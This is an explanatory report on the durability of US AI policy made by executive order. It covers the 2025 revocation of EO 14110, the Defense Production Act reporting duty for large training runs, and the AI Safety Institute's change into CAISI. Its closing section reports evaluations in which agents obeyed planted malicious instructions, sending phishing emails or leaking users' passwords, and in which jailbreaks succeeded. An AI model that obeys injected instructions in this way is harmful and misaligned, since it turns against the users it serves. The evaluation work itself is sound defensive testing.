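# Durability of US AI governance by executive order after the January 2025 revocation

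## The 2023 order, its revocation, and how orders, rules and statutes are undone

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it by signing another. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), which aimed to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe, secure and trustworthy. It was the centrepiece of federal AI policy until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a few hours into his new term.

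Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, so no statute kept the order's requirements in force after it was revoked. Some of what agencies had done under the order survived anyway, and some of it ended quickly. A measure's durability, meaning whether it keeps its legal force and practical effect when the presidency changes hands or a president changes course, depends largely on its legal form, because presidential orders, agency guidance, regulations and acts of Congress are each undone in a different way.

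### What the 2023 order set in motion

Most of the order consisted of tasks for the government, many with deadlines. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 150 separate requirements. They followed eight principles covering matters such as safety, competition, privacy and civil rights. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it). The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model could help someone with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Two days after the signing, the Commerce secretary announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST to support the work.

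The order placed one main set of duties on private developers, and did so indirectly. In section 4.2, Biden instructed the Commerce secretary to require companies to report on the training, security and safety testing of very large models. The power to compel the companies came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. This kind of power, called statutory authority, outlasts any order that uses it.

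In October 2024, on the order's first anniversary and about three months before Trump took office, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action the order required in its first year, "more than one hundred in all". The White House was assessing its own administration, and outsiders had been able to confirm only part of its earlier claims. For Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, researchers counted a task as implemented only if they could find public evidence of it apart from the White House's own fact sheets. They confirmed 11 of the 21 requirements that were due within 90 days and that the White House had claimed as complete, and judged eight of the other ten to be in progress. At 180 days they confirmed 49 of 69. They last updated the status of individual tasks in June 2024, so the October claim of full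 completion rests on the government's word.

Dividing the hundred-odd actions by the 150 requirements would not give a valid completion rate, because the two lists use different units (at 90 days Stanford matched 29 White House "actions" to 31 of its own "requirements") and some of the 150 requirements had no deadline or could never be finished.

Agencies had been busy, but much of what they produced had little legal force, and the White House also counted some minor steps as "completed". Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose a regulation making US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Commerce proposed one in January 2024, and the White House marked the task complete, although a proposed rule is only a draft for public comment and binds nobody. The White House listed the reporting duty for developers as "implemented", while Stanford listed it as "in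 progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report.

### The revocation and the review that followed

Trump revoked the 2023 order with one line of Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Section 2 of the text in the Federal Register (2025) lists 78 presidential actions for revocation, including the AI order as item (ggg), and gives no reason for revoking it. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and what it calls climate extremism, but does not mention AI. The oldest orders on the list dated from Biden's first day in office, and the most recent was four days old. Biden had signed three of them to revoke earlier presidents' actions.

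Item (ggg) cancelled the instruction but left in place what agencies had already done in response. The 2023 order had told agencies how to use legal powers that Congress gave them, and guidance or a rule issued under those powers remains in place until someone with authority over it withdraws it. Section 4 of Trump's order reflects this in a standard clause, found in most modern orders, that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency".

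Hence a second step. Section 3(b) of the same order told the heads of the president's domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked actions, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed an order specific to AI, Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its section 5(a), as the Federal Register (2025) prints it, works in stages:

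1. Three White House officials (the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions taken" under the 2023 order.
2. Together with the agencies, they pick out whatever is or may be inconsistent with a new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
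3. Agency heads then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".
4. Where an agency cannot finish at once, it grants every exemption that the existing rules allow until it can.

The third and fourth stages use the word "propose" and provide exemptions for the interval, which would be unnecessary if the White House could cancel everything by command. Section 5's drafters knew that some agency actions might have legal force of their own. Section 5(b) separately gave the White House budget director 60 days to revise two of the budget office's memoranda on the government's own use of AI. Trump set no deadline for the wider review and did not require the reviewers to publish a list of their findings.

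### How each kind of measure comes to an end

Executive orders are easier to undo than rules or statutes, because the president can revoke one by signing another. Courts provide little check. **Between Two Fires**, a manuscript on how presidents change each other's orders, notes that executive orders are not reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how agencies make decisions, and that plaintiffs struggle to show they have standing to sue over them. The president therefore does not have to justify a revocation. The standard example of the resulting reversals is the "Mexico City policy", a ban on US aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Ronald Reagan introduced it in the 1980s, and since then Democratic presidents have dropped it and Republican ones have brought it back.

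Guidance, an agency's non-binding statement of policy or recommended practice, is nearly as easy to undo. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts it from public notice and comment when it is issued, so the agency can usually withdraw it without them too. NIST's guidelines for AI developers are an example.

An agency can abandon a proposed rule simply by never finalizing it. Agencies sometimes publish a formal withdrawal, but the effect on the companies the rule would have covered is the same either way.

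A final rule, by contrast, has the force of law, and an agency that wants to repeal it must normally go through the same process that created it: publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones, and issue a decision with reasons. (The Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to skip notice and comment for "good cause", an exception that courts read narrowly.) Anyone the repeal harms can then sue, and a court will strike it down if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the leading case, the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, repealing a rule takes as much justification as making one. The Transportation Department had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts. Under Reagan it rescinded the requirement, reasoning that the safety gain was in doubt because nearly all carmakers would choose belts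 that drivers could detach. The Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

This requires only that the agency give reasons. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Court added that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old. The agency must explain more fully if the change contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy. A determined administration can therefore repeal most final rules, but it will need competent lawyers and time, often a year or more.

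The same test occasionally protects something much less formal than a rule. In 2012 Barack Obama's homeland security department created a programme called DACA by memorandum. It protected people who had come to the United States as children from being deported, and let them work. Trump's department ended it in 2017. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) the Supreme Court agreed that the department could end the programme, but ruled by five votes to four that it had done so unlawfully. Officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the other benefits, or weighed how far people had built their lives around the programme. As a result, DACA outlasted Trump's first term.

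The ruling does little to protect AI policy. A voluntary testing guideline gives nobody a job or a right to stay in the country, so few people could show a court how its withdrawal had harmed them.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent final rule by simple majorities in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate, if it acts within a limited window after the agency submits the rule and the president signs the resolution. Rules from the last months of a session get a new window in the next one, so a new Congress can cancel an outgoing president's late rules. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so hurrying out a rule before an election can leave the agency worse off than not issuing it.

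A statute is the hardest to undo. Only Congress can repeal or amend it, which ordinarily takes passage by both houses, the president's signature and, in practice, 60 Senate votes to end debate. Courts can strike a statute down, but a president cannot.

David Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* (2024) that statutes may last partly because of who wanted them. In his formal model, interest groups press Congress and the president for a policy. Strong groups win a statute and can later defend it. Weak groups settle for unilateral action by a friendly president, then lose it under a hostile one because they are still weak. In the model, statutes would therefore outlast orders even if both were equally easy to repeal. Foster does not deny that legal obstacles also matter, but a statute without interest groups to defend it may be less secure than its legal form suggests.

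### Weakening a measure without repealing it

A measure can also lose its practical effect while it remains legally in force. Foster's main example is cannabis, which remained illegal under federal law while Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on people complying with state legalisation. Courts rarely interfere with such choices. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an agency's decision not to enforce is presumptively beyond judicial review.

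An administration can also weaken a policy by cutting staff or withholding money. An office that depends on a few dozen specialists can lose most of its capacity through departures and a hiring freeze, even if its legal mandate is unchanged. Funding is better protected, at least in law. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending can withhold the money for 45 days of session, but the government must then release it unless Congress has agreed to the cancellation.

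Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded the Obama-era cannabis memos in January 2018, but two years later federal enforcement had still not visibly resumed. By then the legal industry had grown large enough to defend itself. Kenneth Lowande and Michael Poznansky describe a more physical obstacle to reversing a policy. Obama recalled certain armoured vehicles and grenade launchers from local police in 2015, and Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the revocation did not increase the amount of equipment in circulation. Much of what police had returned was already scrap. Some of Michigan's armoured vehicles had gone to a National Guard site, where soldiers destroyed them in target practice.

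### How often presidents revoke each other's orders

Revoking an order is easy but has historically been uncommon. The standard study, political scientist Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), examines the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to estimate an order's risk of being revoked in a given year if it has lasted that long. The model combines fixed features of an order with the changing politics around it. According to Foster's summary, orders last longer when the sitting president is ideologically close to the one who issued them, when they rest on firm statutory authority, and when they date from a period of divided government. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* attributes the effect of divided government to the higher quality and wider consensus of orders that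 a president writes under scrutiny from a hostile Congress.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected Thrower's data and extended them to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders in total. Presidents had never revoked 74% of them. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party held both the presidency and Congress when the order was issued. Orders that moved or committed government property or personnel were about 6.6 points less likely to be revoked.

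In their supplement, Lowande and Poznansky count about 1,600 revocations and point out that a single Reagan order of 1986 revoked more than 360 orders, most of them long obsolete. That order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data. They also found that adding or dropping control variables could reverse the sign of most of Thrower's results. The result for disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust.

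Other counts give different rates. *Between Two Fires*, which covers 1955 to 2013 and excludes ceremonial orders, finds that presidents revoked 972 of 2,951 orders (33%), an average risk of about 1.1% a year. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017), found that presidents since Truman had reversed only 12% of 4,244 orders, and that a change of party made little difference. Their highest total for any president is 64 reversals, so they cannot have counted Reagan's sweep in the same way.

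By any of these measures, the January 2025 revocations were highly unusual. Pfiffner and Lee found that no newly elected president up to Obama had reversed more than eight orders in the first 30 days. Trump revoked 78 items on his first day, including 67 of the 162 executive orders Biden had signed. That is about 41%, compared with a historical average of 11% over a whole term.

Biden issued the 2023 order under divided government, which in Thrower's account should have helped it survive. But the next president came from the other party and had campaigned on repealing it. The order also mostly called for plans, guidelines and reports, the kind of content that Lowande and Poznansky find is easiest to reverse. Herhalt, interviewing Thrower for the Hoover Institution, cited an average of up to thirteen years before a president revokes an order completely, while the 2023 order lasted 448 days.

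## The duty of AI developers to report large training runs

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order, which required developers of very large models to report to the government, was the closest the order came to regulating AI companies. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the section gave the government no way to stop them from doing either. Although the reporting duty was based on a statute, the Defense Production Act, it ended less than a year after the Commerce Department first used it.

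### Who had to report, and what

According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had built-in safeguards.

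Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the finished parameters, which are what a thief would need to copy), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST had written its red-teaming guidelines, companies had to report the results of any model tests they had already run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

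Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report it, along with its location and total computing power. This applied whether or not they trained models themselves.

### What counted as large

Before training a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so a duty to report planned training needs a measure that developers can estimate in advance. The order used the number of arithmetic operations in training. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

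Engineers estimate the figure with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10^26. The same model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a developer that trains it on 17 trillion, using 1.02 × 10^26 operations, has to report.

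The calculated size of a training run depends on which parameters are included and how operations are counted. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those belong in the formula, so a model advertised as having a trillion parameters could fall far below the reporting threshold. Chip engineers sometimes count a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation, which would halve the total, but the Commerce Department later proposed counting them as two.

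A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard training chip of the time, at the precision then usual for training. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Reports on clusters would therefore have shown officials who could train a reportable model within weeks.

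### Whether the Defense Production Act stretched this far

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president prioritise government orders over a manufacturer's other work and subsidise production. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 relied instead on section 705 of the Act, which lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This includes information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

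Barack Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, and Commerce passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The bureau regularly surveys whole industries, usually about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research (Federal Register, 2024). Companies must answer, and a wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, which helps explain why outsiders never learned which AI developers had reported.

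Republicans in Congress objected early. In March 2024 Nancy Mace chaired a House subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics thought that Biden had taken a law about military production and used it to supervise the safety of commercial software. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose economic tool by stretching the meaning of "national defense".

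Commerce set out its case for the reporting duty in September 2024. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, signals equipment and security software already used AI, and that the largest models could make their products better. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce also asked about dangerous capabilities because, it said, the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons.

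The argument works well for questions about supply, reliability and security, which resemble what the bureau asks other industries, but less well for questions about dangerous capabilities. Whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen has little to do with industry's ability to equip the armed forces, and if the survey power extends to any product that an enemy might misuse, it covers a great many products. The order also called for reports "on an ongoing basis", whereas an industry survey normally covers a single point in time.

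A company that sued would have had some help from recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles questions of vast economic and political significance, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. In the government's favor, Congress wrote section 705 broadly, and the burden was small. Commerce estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year for all the companies together. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

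### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce issued its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. It went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. On 11 September the bureau proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine and adjusted the thresholds.

| | Default in the 2023 order | Commerce's proposal |
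|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

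Without the single-site condition, a company could no longer avoid the duty by splitting a cluster between two sites joined by a fast enough link. The faster network requirement, however, would have excluded some clusters. The phrase "without sparsity" clarified which chip speed to count, because chipmakers often advertise a doubled speed that a chip reaches only when it can skip half of its multiplications.

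A company that exceeded a threshold, or expected to within six months, would email the bureau to say so by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the bureau.

The proposal left at least one gap. Biden's threshold applied to the total computing power used to train a model, but Commerce's applied to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations. The bureau counted later stages such as fine-tuning as training but did not explain whether a developer should add up successive runs on the same model. A developer with a first run of 9 × 10^25 operations and a later one of 2 × 10^25 would have exceeded Biden's threshold but arguably not Commerce's.

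### The models that crossed the line

In its September proposal, the bureau wrote that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the model and cluster thresholds. That range is oddly wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry seven months earlier, although the Act's secrecy rule may explain it.

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the general model most likely to have crossed the threshold before the revocation. In early January 2025, Musk announced that Grok 3 had finished pretraining, the main phase of training, with ten times the computing power of Grok 2. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the total at several times 10^26 operations. If both are right, xAI passed the threshold shortly before Trump revoked the order.

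The biological threshold was much easier to reach. The start-up EvolutionaryScale said it used about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, to train ESM3, a protein model it released in June 2024.

### What ended in January 2025 and what did not

Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration, and Commerce never finalized the rule. It is unclear whether the department has formally withdrawn the proposal, but it imposes no duty on developers either way. Commerce had compelled reporting only through its January 2024 survey, so developers had no standing federal duty to report a training run after Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models aims at voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California and New York have put the 10^26 figure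 into state law.

The survey power survived because Obama's 2012 delegation is not among the 78 actions that Trump revoked. A Commerce secretary could therefore send AI developers another compulsory survey without a new order from the president. The bureau still surveys other industries. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations involved in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

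Section 705, however, has an expiry date. Congress has always passed the Defense Production Act for limited periods, and the survey power is not among the four provisions that the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's own research staff, lists as not expiring. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has reauthorised the Act at least 53 times, with two lapses in the past 40 years. The first lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, and the second came in October and November 2025, after the revocation.

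Since then Congress has extended the Act a few months at a time:

- In November 2025 it moved the expiry date to 30 January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records.
- In December 2025 it used the annual defence authorisation act to move the date to 30 September 2026.
- In September 2026 it moved the date again, to 11 December 2026, in one clause of a stopgap spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House.

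The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill for a longer extension of the Defense Production Act, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The bill's main changes concern priority contracts, loans, critical minerals and public health. Support for the Act is clearly broad, but that did not prevent the 2025 lapse. In early December 2026, the power Biden used to create the reporting duty was days from expiring again.

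### The companion rule for cloud providers

Foreign developers can rent clusters from American cloud companies. To address this, Biden's order called for a rule requiring US providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024. Until Commerce chose its own definition, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's size threshold.

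Many foreign customers buy through resellers, so providers would also have had to make foreign resellers pass on the same information and verify their customers' identities. The order listed the details resellers should keep, including names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses used to log in. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office.

This proposal had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings with foreigners. Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. Trump used it on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, to order rules on verifying foreign cloud customers, and Biden later added the reports on AI training.

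Presidents must report to Congress on their use of emergency powers, so Trump had to report the revocation. He did so in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, eight weeks later. The letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), says that the 2023 order had amended Obama's order and that the emergency over cyberattacks "remains in effect". Congress did not have to approve anything. The developers' duty to report training runs required no such notice, because the Defense Production Act does not depend on a declared emergency.

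Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, so Commerce still had a presidential instruction to write the cloud proposal's rules on customers' identities. It no longer had one for the other part of the proposal, collecting reports on those customers' AI training.

### Whether a final rule would have lasted

If Commerce had finished its reporting rule for developers in December 2024, the revocation would not have cancelled it, and on 21 January 2025 companies would still have had a legal duty to report. Commerce cited the 2023 order as one source of its authority, but it also cited the Defense Production Act and Obama's delegation of powers under that act, and it wrote the thresholds and deadlines into the rule itself.

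The new administration could have undone a reporting rule in several ways, most cleanly through Congress. Any final rule based on a September proposal would have come late enough in Biden's term for the next Congress to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act. Republicans held both houses in 2025 and used that law against more than a dozen rules from late in his term. Cancelling the reporting rule would also have barred future administrations from issuing a similar one unless Congress authorized it.

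Commerce could also have repealed the rule, probably faster than most agencies could repeal theirs. The Defense Production Act exempts regulations issued under it from the usual rulemaking procedure and requires only publication and at least 30 days for comments, which is what Commerce allowed in 2024. A court could probably still have required Commerce to explain the repeal, but the companies would have welcomed having less paperwork, and hardly anyone else would have had standing to sue.

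Another rule from the same bureau suggests that Commerce might not have bothered to formally repeal a reporting rule. On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the bureau published the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights. GAO, Congress's audit office, records that Commerce announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. Commerce made the announcement by press release and told its officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau did not send the White House a final rule for review until February 2026. That rule was meant to rescind parts of the original, but the bureau withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Ten months after the announcement, the formal repeal was still unfinished and the AI Diffusion rule had no practical effect. The comparison is imperfect,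 because Congress has largely shielded export rules from the court review that a reporting rule would probably have faced.

The reporting rule would have been even easier to leave unenforced, because it worked in two steps. Companies had to send only a short email on their own initiative. They would have disclosed anything substantive, such as the security of the weights or the results of safety tests, only in reply to the bureau's questions. If officials had asked no questions, companies could have fully complied with the rule while telling the government almost nothing.

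A final rule might have kept some reports coming for a few months. Careful companies might have continued filing because a later administration could have punished them for stopping, and to repeal the rule formally, Commerce would have had to explain publicly why it no longer wanted the information. But to protect the rule from cancellation by the new Congress, Commerce would have had to finish it by about the summer of 2024, before it had published its proposal. Even with a final rule in place, the bureau's new leaders would have decided which questions to send.

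## The AI Safety Institute and its successor

Biden's 2023 order never mentioned the US AI Safety Institute. Gina Raimondo, his Commerce secretary, set it up inside NIST, which operates under its own statutes. One of them, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, directs NIST to support voluntary standards, benchmarks and good practice for AI. Congress also set aside up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 budget. Trump could therefore revoke the whole order without closing the institute.

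But no statute set out the institute's duties or required Commerce to keep it. Raimondo had created it with an announcement, and a later secretary could rename, redirect or close it just as easily.

### The 2024 agreements and the first tests

In August 2024 the institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Both companies took part voluntarily, and the institute had no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

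The institute published results anyway. Its first report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers tests it ran alongside the UK's AI Safety Institute before Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024. US staff tested four things:

- **Hacking.** The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, and the best comparison model solved 35%. That is 13 challenges against 14, so the two were about equal.
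- **AI development.** Working as an agent, the model tried to improve other machine-learning models, on a scale where 100% meant the best improvement humans had achieved. It averaged 57%, and the best comparison model 48%.
- **Biology.** On multiple-choice research questions the model mostly scored well below human experts. With bioinformatics software to help, it sometimes beat them.
- **Safeguards.** Publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse) worked in most cases.

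A month later, NIST published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. o1 solved 18 of the same 40 hacking challenges (45%), including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. It did as well as the comparison models at AI development. The version the testers received had trouble using software tools, so they built workarounds, but a better-tuned version might have scored higher. Specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped with the cyber and biology tests, which an office of about 30 people could hardly have staffed alone.

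Each company saw the findings before it released its model, but the public didn't see them until four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. NIST called both sets of results preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources.

### From the institute to CAISI

The day after the revocation, Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the institute had about 30 staff in Washington and San Francisco and that its future was in doubt. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

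CAISI kept part of the old institute's remit. It was to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, a role Biden had given the institute in nearly the same words in an October 2024 memorandum. Lutnick also kept cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons on the list of risks to study. He added risks from foreign AI, including hidden backdoors and censorship, and a duty to resist regulation abroad that he considered burdensome.

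By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of US AI, tracking competition with China, helping to deploy US AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. None of them mentions safety. The word was also dropped from the name of the international group of government testing bodies that the institute had convened in November 2024, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the group, although the institute did not take that name until seven months after the group was convened.

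NIST's guidance documents changed less than its mission statements. The best-known one, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, predates Biden's order and fulfils a requirement of the 2020 act. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not call for similar edits to the institute's draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, whose second version had come out days before the revocation. Those guidelines were still on NIST's list of CAISI publications in mid-2026, where notes on some of the older entries explained the change of name. By then CAISI had added guidance on the statistics of model evaluations (AI 800-3) and on monitoring AI systems after deployment (AI 800-4). All of these documents are voluntary, so the new administration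 gave up nothing by leaving them online.

### What CAISI tested, and how

The Action Plan also directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The first, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

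The differences in security were greater. CAISI's staff gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, in a test that had no equivalent in the 2024 reports.

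Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation makes it harder to believe that the center had become a marketing office for American companies. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

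NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* is also more careful about method than anything the institute published in 2024. To combine scores from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a technique from exam marking called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

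Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then put ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving any given task (3 to the power of 460/200). If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

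CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old. Part of the reason for the disagreement is visible in the individual scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
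| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek did well on familiar tests and worse on the last three, which its own report had left out. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The eight-month lag still depends on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

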